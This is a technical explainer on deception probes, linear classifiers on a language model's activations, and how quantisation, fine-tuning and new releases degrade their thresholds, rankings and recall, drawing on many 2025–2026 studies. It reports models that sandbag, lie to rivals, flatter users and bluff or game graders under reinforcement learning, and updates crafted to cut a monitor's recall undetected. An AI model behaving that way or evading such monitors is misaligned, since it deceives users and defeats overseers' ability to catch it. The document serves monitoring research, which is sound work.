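# Recalibrating or retraining a deception probe after a language model update

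## What a deception probe consists of and what a model update can break

A deception probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and scores how likely a response is to be deceptive. A competent lie can read like an honest answer, so the probe gives developers a check that doesn't rely on wording alone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, which excludes mistakes and hallucinations. In practice, developers train most probes on simpler cases, such as lies the model was instructed to tell, and hope that the same internal signal is present in other kinds of deception.

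A probe is fitted to one version of one model. When developers change the model, the probe's operators can adjust its threshold, correct its inputs without new labels, or retrain it on labelled examples from the new version. The work required increases roughly in that order. Researchers have so far tested these repairs mostly on probes for harmful requests or private data, and the results may not hold for deception probes.

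### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a change and adds it on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

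h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + F(h(ℓ − 1)),

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ and F is the computation that layer ℓ performs. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the contribution of every layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation, in the sense used here, is the value of the sum at one layer and one token.

The length of the vector is the model's width. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for instance, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a response of 100 tokens produces 3,200 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. A probe usually takes its input from a single layer. The individual numbers, or features, have no meaning fixed in advance. The layers learn together, each adapting to what the others add to the stream, and further training can change what any feature represents.

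### Building a linear probe

The usual recipe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it step by step. The experimenter presents a plain factual statement as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. These examples are off-policy because the model processes the response but did not write it. In an on-policy example, the monitored model wrote the response itself.

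The experimenter records the activation at the chosen layer for each token of the response except the last five. Without those tokens, a fragment such as "The blue whale is the" could still end truthfully or falsely, so a classifier trained on such fragments cannot simply learn to recognise false facts. It has to separate the two classes by the effect of the instruction.

Next comes standardisation. Some features run to large values and others stay near zero, so each feature j is put on a common scale:

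z_j(x) = (h_j(x) − m_j) / d_j,

where m_j and d_j are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the training examples. Logistic regression then finds a weight for every feature and a constant b, so that the score

s(x) = w·z(x) + b

comes out high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. The term w·z(x) means: multiply each standardised feature by its weight and add up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. The fitting procedure also penalises large weights, because a classifier with thousands of features and a small training set could otherwise fit accidents of the data.

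A response has many tokens, and the usual practice is to average their scores. Because the formula is linear, averaging the activations first and then scoring the average gives the same result at this stage. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, average the activations first. Their probes use the same formula, but to detect harmful prompts rather than deception.

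The last part of the probe is the threshold T, the score at or above which it flags a response. Shire and Kim set T to the lowest score that at most 1% of a stored set of harmless prompts reach. With 1,000 such prompts, T is near the tenth-highest score, so its value depends on a handful of unusual prompts. With 5,000, T is near the fiftieth-highest score and varies less from one set of prompts to another.

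### Error rates and rankings

The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that the probe flags. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of deceptive responses that it flags. The two rates at the threshold in use are the probe's operating point. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random deceptive response scores above a random honest one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every honest response scores above every deceptive one.

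For example, a probe might score five honest responses at −3, −2, −1, 0 and 2, and four deceptive ones at 1, 3, 4 and 5. If it flags scores of 2 or higher, it flags one of the five honest responses (a false-positive rate of 20%) and three of the four deceptive ones (a true-positive rate of 75%). The deceptive response scores higher in 19 of the 20 pairs of a deceptive and an honest response, so AUROC is 0.95. If an update raises all nine scores by 2, every pair keeps its order and AUROC stays at 0.95, but at the old threshold the false-positive rate doubles to 40% and the true-positive rate rises to 100%. Moving the threshold to 4 restores both original rates.

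A probe with a high AUROC can also have poor recall even without a model update. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, includes a linear probe for falsification that reaches an AUROC of 0.979. The probe catches 56.8% of falsifying runs when the threshold is set for 2% false positives on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. A monitor that watches a large volume of traffic has to keep its false positive rate this low, and at such rates a few high-scoring honest responses determine the threshold.

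### The reference design

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, built their probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They used two training sets. One is the set of instructed pairs described above. The other consists of short role-play scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). They tested the probes on deliberately different data in which the model, among other things, concealed insider trading, underperformed on purpose in a safety evaluation ("sandbagging"), or played a deceptive role. Across the test sets, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression did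 best among the designs Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared.

They set the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to deception. This makes the probe look somewhat better than it is, because an honest answer from a model under pressure to hide a trade may well score higher than a soup recipe. The false-positive rate could therefore exceed 1% on the honest responses that most resemble deceptive ones.

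The reported recall on the role-playing test was 96%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute and could reproduce that figure only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The code pooled the scores of all tokens in the calibration chats and took the 99th percentile, whereas the described method computes one average score per response and picks the threshold that 1% of responses reach. With the calibration corrected, recall fell to 73.2%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a separate reproduction at layer 22 of the same model, with 1,000 Alpaca responses as controls, that had a recall of 86.7% and an AUROC of 0.963. The three set-ups may differ in other details too, but the calibration procedure has to stay the same when a probe is compared before and after a model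 update, because changing the procedure can itself change recall.

The design also had weaknesses that no update caused. Von Klinski and colleagues tested both probes on Llama 3.3 70B playing characters such as a flat-earther. With true and false answers under the same character prompt, the instructed-pairs probe scored an AUROC of 0.438, worse than chance, and the role-play probe scored 0.819. On a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets for a probe built with the default instructions. The wording of those instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. Someone who retrains a probe after an update and rewrites the instructions at the same time will therefore struggle to tell which change affected its performance. Restoring a frozen probe (one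 trained on the old version and applied unchanged to the new) to its former accuracy also restores the weaknesses it had before the update.

Newer probes are trained on far more data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses 163,016 mostly off-policy transcripts and reports a median AUROC of 0.94 on seven models trained to hide a goal, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier probe on the same models. The instructed-pairs probe is still the easiest to analyze component by component.

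### Kinds of update

Operators often train an activation monitor once and leave it unchanged while the underlying model changes, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). The old probe can run on the new model only if the model's width is the same, because a probe with 4,096 weights cannot be applied to a vector of 5,120 features. The layer count should also match, because otherwise "layer 22" may refer to a different stage of the computation.

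| Update | What changes | Layer count and width |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | The precision of the stored weights, or of the arithmetic | Same |
| Fine-tuning with a small adapter | A low-rank correction to some weight matrices | Same |
| Further post-training | The weights | Same |
| New release in the same family | The weights, and often settings, chat format or tokeniser | Often the same |
| New architecture | Everything | Usually different |

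*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) studied the first two rows, with probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusals. Quantisation rounds a model's numbers to fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a pair of thin matrices beside each large one. An operator can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the weights, and the QLoRA variant trains it on top of a quantised model. All of these changes keep the architecture and the tokeniser, so each layer of the updated model corresponds to the same layer of the original.

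Shire and Kim also study probes for harmful prompts, using 18 pairs of public models that mainly cover the next two rows. Post-training takes a model through stages, such as supervised training on example answers and then training on preferences between answers. OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, two openly documented model families, publish a checkpoint after each stage, so researchers can track a probe from stage to stage. None of the 18 pairs changes the layer count or the width, but seven change some other setting, and a probe can fail after such a release even when the weights have little to do with it. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 dropped a limit on how far back each token can attend and changed a constant in the encoding of word order. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a default system message that its predecessor lacked, so the same user prompt reaches the model inside different text.

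An old probe may not fit a new model even within the same family. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the width differs. Models from different families differ even more. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists 32 layers for Llama-3.1-8B and 62 for Gemma-3-27B. In those cases the old probe's weights can't be multiplied with the new model's activations, and the operator needs either a map between the two activation spaces or a new probe.

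### Four parts that can go out of date

When the frozen probe does run, its scoring formula shows what can go wrong. The score is b plus the sum over all features j of w_j (h_j − m_j) / d_j. The operator compares this score with T.

The **threshold**, T, is a point in the upper tail of the old model's honest scores. If an update shifts or stretches those scores, a different share of honest responses will score above T, even if the ranking of responses stays the same. Recalibration corrects this by choosing a new threshold or rescaling the scores.

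The **feature statistics**, the means m_j and spreads d_j, describe the old model. If the new model adds a fixed amount δ_j to feature j on every response, every score shifts by the same total, the sum of w_j δ_j / d_j, and a new threshold corrects this completely. A new threshold may not be enough if the spreads change. If one feature's spread doubles and the others stay the same, that feature counts twice as much in the score as it did in training. This can change how responses rank, and no threshold can restore the original ranking. Restandardisation updates the statistics by re-estimating each feature's mean and spread on the new model.

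An update can preserve the information a deception probe relies on but move it to different features, so the probe's weights no longer match the model's coordinates. Suppose a model has only two features, the first carries the difference between honest and deceptive responses, and the probe has weights (1, 0). If training rotates the space by 90 degrees, the difference moves to the second feature, but the probe still scores the first. Restandardisation cannot correct this because it adjusts each feature separately, without mixing them. Realignment corrects it by fitting a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's coordinates.

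A model update can leave the probe's direction, w, pointing the wrong way, because the new model may represent deception differently relative to everything else or deceive in ways that the training examples did not cover. A map fitted on general text does not fix this, even if it accurately converts the new model's activations back to the old model's space. Retraining replaces w by fitting new weights on labelled activations from the new model.

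A fall in AUROC means that a stale threshold is not the only fault, but it does not show which of the other three parts has failed. Retraining replaces all three at once, but the threshold T still has to be set again because the new weights produce scores on a new scale.

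## How updates move probe scores, error rates and rankings

In the earlier example with nine responses, an update raised every score by the same amount, which kept the ranking the same but left the threshold too low. An update can also move the two classes' scores closer together, and then no threshold gives the old error rates. The two problems need different repairs, and a check that detects one can miss the other.

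### Shifted scores and lost separation

Suppose that honest responses have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that deceptive responses have the same spread around a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of honest responses and 75% of deceptive ones. For two normal distributions with equal spread,

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2),

where d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Here d′ is 3 and AUROC is 0.983. The table shows what three different updates would do if the operator left the threshold at 2.33.

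| Effect of the update | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All scores rise by 0.8 | 6% | 93% | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by 0.8 | 0.1% | 45% | 0.983 |
| The deceptive mean falls from 3 to 2 | 1% | 37% | 0.921 |

After either shift, moving the threshold by the same 0.8 restores both original rates. In the last row, where the deceptive mean falls to 2, AUROC drops by only 0.06, but a monitor with a strict threshold loses half its recall. Restoring 75% recall requires lowering the threshold to 1.33 and accepting a false-positive rate of 9%.

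Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, used constructed scores to simulate a shift in the scores and attenuation, which weakens the signal relative to the noise. A large shift cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550 but did not change AUROC, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. Attenuation lowered AUROC by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17–37% of the lost accuracy. To tell the two apart, Varshney recommends regressing the new model's scores on the old model's scores for the same inputs. Finding out how often each kind of damage happens in practice requires measurements on real updates.

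### Rankings after quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan applied frozen probes to a total of 21 updated versions of two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured changes in AUROC. The experiment covered four monitoring tasks and six layers, with five probes per layer, each trained on a different subsample of the data. This gave 2,520 results, which are far from independent because they all come from the same 21 updates.

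The four monitors cover harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and refusals, and none of them detects deception. The high-stakes examples come from synthetic templates, and the refusal monitor, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separates unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 and an unusable probe as one with an AUROC below 0.70 after the update. Duan would have excluded probes that started below 0.75, but every probe met that threshold.

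| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantised weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
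| QLoRA adapter | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning accounts for 752 of the 768 big drops. Adapters damaged almost exactly the same cells whether they were kept separate or merged into the model, so the damage comes from the change in the weights rather than how the operator serves the adapter. QLoRA did the most damage, even though 4-bit quantisation alone did hardly any. But the only QLoRA adapter was trained on safety data, while the LoRA rows average over general, safety and privacy adapters, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training on a quantised model.

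Results varied as much between monitors as between updates. Big drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. Some of the adapters trained the models to rewrite text that contained personal data, which probably explains part of the damage to the personal-data probes. The refusal-compliance probes stayed comparatively stable even when an adapter retrained refusal, so training a model on a behaviour does not always spoil the ranking of a probe for that behaviour.

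The order changes at the strict thresholds that a deception monitor needs. The high-stakes probes lost only 0.014 of AUROC at the median, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the personal-data probes. These recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so one or two prompts determine the 1% threshold.

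Duan's main experiment used probes that read the last token of the prompt, whereas a deception probe reads the response. In a side experiment with only 12 cells, AUROC fell more for probes on responses (by 0.082) than for probes on prompts (by 0.030). The response probes were not deception probes either, but they are the closest the experiment comes to a deception probe's usual set-up.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail before running them on the updated model. The predictor used the monitoring task, the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and measures of the old activations, such as the distance between the centres of the two classes. Duan compared it with lookup tables of average past damage, scoring both by how well they ranked the cells (Spearman correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking). On types of update that were absent from the training data,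 the predictor scored 0.717 and the best table scored 0.581. When only 30% of the cells could be rechecked, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the simpler methods.

The advantage was smaller for an unfamiliar monitor (0.669 against 0.617) and smaller still for an unfamiliar model (0.669 against 0.643), where it fell below the 0.05 margin that Duan had set in advance. Someone checking whether a deception probe will still work on a new model faces both an unfamiliar monitor and an unfamiliar model. The predictor also forecasts only changes in AUROC, so it cannot flag a shift in scores that leaves the ranking unchanged.

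### Error rates at a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate and recall of a probe for harmful prompts after a model update, when the operator keeps the old threshold. They report 18 main results, each for one pair of models on one dataset, at the layer where the probe worked best on the old model. They count a result as damaged if the false-positive rate, which starts at about 1%, at least doubles or falls by at least half.

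The first phase of the study, with nine cells, mostly follows base models (trained only to predict text) to their instruction-tuned versions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The second phase follows instruction-tuned models to newer releases and also tracks single steps of post-training. There the rate at least doubled in two of nine cells and fell by more than half in one. Six of the 18 cells show the range:

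| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → instruct | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base → supervised training | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct → Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 0.773 → 0.839 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised → preference training | 1.1 | 0.829 → 0.837 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
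| Qwen2-7B-Instruct → Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 0.743 → 0.697 | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages because it is the average of the ratios from many random splits of the prompts.) AUROC fell by only 0.006, and it changed by no more than that in any of the 18 cells. Recall also rose in all ten cells where the false-positive rate at least doubled, as it does in the worked example when all scores rise.

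The last row is the more dangerous case. The probe missed about a quarter of harmful prompts before the update and nearly two thirds after it. It also raised fewer false alarms, so an operator who watched only for those might have thought the probe had improved. No other cell shows this pattern. The new release also changed two model settings, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

The subject of the training data also affected how far the false-positive rate moved from its target. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B v0.1 on Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset. After only 25 training steps, the rate was off its target by an average factor of about 1.6 across layers for the general data and about 10 for the safety data. More training did not move it further off target.

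A shift changes the score only through its component along the probe's direction, which is the shift's length multiplied by the cosine of its angle to that direction. For harmless prompts at 25 steps, this component works out at about 2.1 standardised units for the safety data and almost zero for the general data, although both shifts were large. Shire and Kim's interpretation, based on only one training run per dataset, is that safety training may have moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. Honesty training could plausibly do the same to a deception probe's scores, but they did not test that.

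An average false-positive rate can also hide a larger rise on the most difficult harmless inputs. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, a probe at layer 16 flagged 48.0% of these prompts, up from 5.3%. When Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on the main dataset rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts about 2.2 times as often. An operator who checks a deception probe only on ordinary honest answers could miss a similar rise among honest answers that resemble deceptive ones.

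A looser threshold makes the relative change in the false-positive rate smaller. In the worked example, a shift of 0.8 multiplies a 1% rate by about six but a 5% rate by only about four. When Shire and Kim set the threshold for 5%, the number of damaged cells fell from 11 to 6. The looser threshold is not necessarily safe, though. They also tested whether the error after the update exceeded the error that the old model already showed from one split of the prompts to another. Among seven pairs on one dataset, they found damage by this test in two at the 1% target and six at the 5% target. They do not know why these results differ from the ratios.

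### Mean and spread of the harmless scores

A shift in the mean is only part of what happened to the harmless scores. In the worked example, a rise of 0.8 takes the false-positive rate to 6%, but if the standard deviation also grows from 1 to 1.3, the rate reaches 12%. Shire and Kim tested whether these two numbers are enough to account for the damage. Their two-moment model takes each harmless prompt's score on the old model, f(x), and converts it to

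f̃(x) = μ₁ + (f(x) − μ₀) · σ₁ / σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The share of converted scores at or above the old threshold is the modelled false-positive rate.

They registered their predictions for the second phase before they had any of its evaluation scores. In 90.5% of 63 cells at several layers, the modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change. The share was 73.0% for a version that moved the mean but kept the old spread. Many of the 63 cells hardly changed, which makes them easy to model. Among the 22 that did change, the shares were 77.3% for the full model and 40.9% for the mean-only version. The model explains damage after the fact, because it takes the new mean and spread from the same prompts used to measure the false-positive rate.

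The same idea gives operators a check that needs no new labels. They run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model, compute the new mean and spread of the scores, and compare the tails of two normal distributions at the old threshold T:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)].

A value of G of at least 2, or at most 0.5, is a warning. Shire and Kim compared this with an AUROC check built from Duan's two criteria, and with two other checks, on 156 cells from the first phase:

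| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula. The AUROC check missed nearly all the damage, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because Shire and Kim defined damage by the false-positive rate. If the deceptive mean falls from 3 to 2 and the honest scores do not change, as in the last row of the worked example, G stays at 1 while recall halves. Only a check that uses deceptive examples can detect this drop in recall.

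Shire and Kim showed that this gap is real by training updates that lowered scores for one category of harmful prompt but not for other prompts. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut recall in that category by at least ten percentage points without triggering either the AUROC check or G. Testing on a small stored set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed all three of these attacks, but Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attacks succeed. The equivalent for a deception probe would be a stored set of labelled lies of each kind the operator cares about.

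### Rotation of the activation space

Comparing the two models' activations directly can be a poor way to decide whether to keep a probe, because the probe may rank prompts about as well as before even when the activations have shifted. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes for harmful requests on four base models. Each had two successors, an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning model made by fine-tuning the base model on text from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors, yet the frozen probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

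If the classes form round clouds of equal spread, a rotation by an angle θ multiplies the distance between their means along the probe's direction by cos θ. For 35 degrees the factor is 0.82, which in the worked example would reduce the gap from 3 to 2.46 and recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 75% to about 55%. On the reasoning models, the frozen probes kept 88–98% of the separation that a newly trained probe found, more than the 82–86% predicted by this formula. This may be because part of the rotation lies in directions that the probe ignores. The size of the angle did not predict the change in AUROC, and directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts.

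A small angle between directions may also be due entirely to sampling error. Varshney estimated a refusal direction in one small model from 89 prompts per class and found that two halves of the same data gave directions about 11 degrees apart, with no update to the model. A threshold can also become unreliable even when activations remain very similar. Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate more than tripled between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, although the similarity of the two models' activations was at least 0.993 at every layer on a standard measure with a maximum of 1.

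Tsatsos's probes also show that false alarms can increase while AUROC stays stable. They flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that sound harmful on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models. Tsatsos used logistic regression's default threshold rather than one set for a target false-alarm rate, so these figures are not comparable with those for a 1% threshold.

### Why the two main studies disagree

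Duan concludes that fine-tuning often spoils the ranking, while Shire and Kim found that the ranking survived but the threshold failed. Much of this disagreement comes from what they measured. Duan did not report the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, and none of Shire and Kim's 18 headline cells has gone stale by Duan's criteria.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because AUROC itself fell further in Duan's experiment. The median change under LoRA was −0.037, compared with about −0.009 in Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs. Shire and Kim used one Mistral model and one dataset for those runs, and say they cannot separate the effects of model, data, task and amount of training. Their main results also come from the probe's best layer, while Duan pooled six layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim's AUROC fell by as much as 0.106.

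Both papers report further limits. Duan tested only two models, and tested three of the five quantisation methods only on Qwen. Shire and Kim's two phases differ in the kind of update, the data and whether the instruction-tuned model received its usual chat format, so the higher damage count in the first phase may not be due to instruction tuning. In three of the second-phase pairs, the text the model received changed along with the weights. Shire and Kim chose the first-phase pairs without a written rule, and none of the models in their study has more than nine billion parameters.

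The studies also differ in token position, which may matter a great deal. Duan's probes used the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the user's message. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared both kinds of position in six base models and their post-trained versions, using probes that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. At the tokens of the text itself, probes moved from one version to the other lost at most 0.15 of d′ on average at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, they lost an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers.

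The last row of the worked example shows a loss of 1 in d′. Laubrock standardised each version's activations separately, so shifts and changes of spread in individual features cannot explain the loss. Probes for false statements and fake hotel reviews, which Laubrock tested only at the last position, mostly lost between 0.5 and 1.1. The result for the text positions is less certain than it looks, because many of those probes already had the highest score possible on the test. The largest loss on the shortest texts, which gave the most informative test, was 0.16. The largest loss on any of the texts was 0.54, in the top layers of OLMo 2 on summaries of textbook chapters.

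Shire and Kim's data also suggest that position matters. When they repeated the second phase at the last position, the verdict changed for three of the nine updates, and the change in AUROC for OLMo 2's first post-training step went from +0.003 to nearly −0.048. They also chose the layers again for this test, so position may not be the only cause. No experiment has yet varied position alone on Duan's updates.

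Laubrock compared two positions, but deception probes usually average over the tokens of a response instead. Duan's small test suggests that probes on responses could be more fragile than probes on prompts. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) does use a deception probe, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters before and after preference training. The share of undetected deception was the same, within error, whether the probe scored responses from the original model's activations or was retrained on the updated model's. But the experiment never applied the old probe to the new activations, so it does not measure how much an update degrades a frozen deception probe.

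## Updates that change how the model lies

A new threshold helps only if the probe still scores deceptive responses above honest ones. After an update it may not, either because the model now deceives in ways the old direction never captured or because its honest responses now score higher than its deceptive ones. An AUROC well below 0.5 indicates the second problem, and the probe then tends to flag honest responses more often than deceptive ones.

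### Reinforcement learning without a probe penalty

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy, 2026) studies models trained on coding tasks by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades each answer. In its runs where the reward did not depend on a probe, the mean AUROC of off-domain deception probes across four models still fell to 0.376, with a standard deviation of 0.261, according to Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). With that mean and standard deviation, some of the values must have been above 0.5, so reversing every score would have helped some probes and harmed others.

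Retraining may not have been enough either. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes the same finding as a result about probes refitted on the trained model. A refitted probe for the coding task itself still separated code that gamed its grader from honest code, but refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. If that description is right, refitting the probe on the old general-purpose examples would not have fixed the monitor, and the operator would have needed examples from the task on which the model learned to cheat.

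Bottman and Oblomkov's own experiment had a milder outcome. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model got some reward for answering "derivable" even without a proof, so it could gain by bluffing. Before this training, they fitted a truth probe, which scores whether the conclusion is derivable rather than whether the model is lying. In ten runs, the trained model gave the honest answer on at most a fifth of the underivable puzzles.

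The frozen truth probe still ranked the puzzles well in those runs, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But with its old threshold, it classed 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, the same wrong answer the model had learned to give. A monitor that looks for disagreement between the probe and the model would have missed those bluffs. In the runs where the model ended up honest, the old threshold still classified 91–99.6% of puzzles correctly. A new threshold would correct most of the errors in the bluffing runs. But the probe was fitted and tested on the same kind of puzzle, so its continued ability to rank them is consistent with the success of the task-specific probes in the coding experiment.

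Ordinary post-training can also change how a model represents one kind of lie relative to others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on simple true and false statements, then tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 on the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 on the chat versions. Each version had its own probe, so an outdated threshold or a change of coordinates cannot explain the drop. On the 70B chat model, a probe trained on every kind of example, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. That model therefore still encoded the information needed to detect sycophantic lies, but training on simple statements no longer produced a probe that used it well.

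### A truth probe that may read something else

It is tempting to conclude from an AUROC far below chance that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu shows that the training labels alone can produce the same result. In the experiment, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The task is to tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite one. Suppose that an experimenter trains a probe for the true bit on ally trials only:

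| Trial | True bit | Answer the task asks for | Score if the probe reads the truth | Score if the probe reads the requested answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | High | High |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Low | Low |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | High | Low |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | Low | High |

On ally trials the true bit and the requested answer are always the same, so nothing in the training data can show which of them the probe reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. The same scores therefore satisfy

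AUROC for the requested answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on rival trials is also a probe for the requested answer with an AUROC of 0.9, because the two sets of labels are opposites on those trials. This holds whatever the model does internally.

Jayabahu tested the argument on models that had learned to lie from rewards and on models that were simply told to. The models answered with letters whose meaning changed at random from trial to trial, so a fixed letter could not stand for a fixed bit. The table gives the AUROC for the true bit on held-out rival trials, at the final layer:

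| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying (mean of 3 runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for lying | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded but gives every rival the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

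The true bit was still readable in all of these models, including those where the ally-only probe ranked it almost perfectly backwards. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples.

A bigger limitation is that the prompt contains the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the input. Jayabahu built a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model lied reliably in this version, so it has not reproduced the main result.

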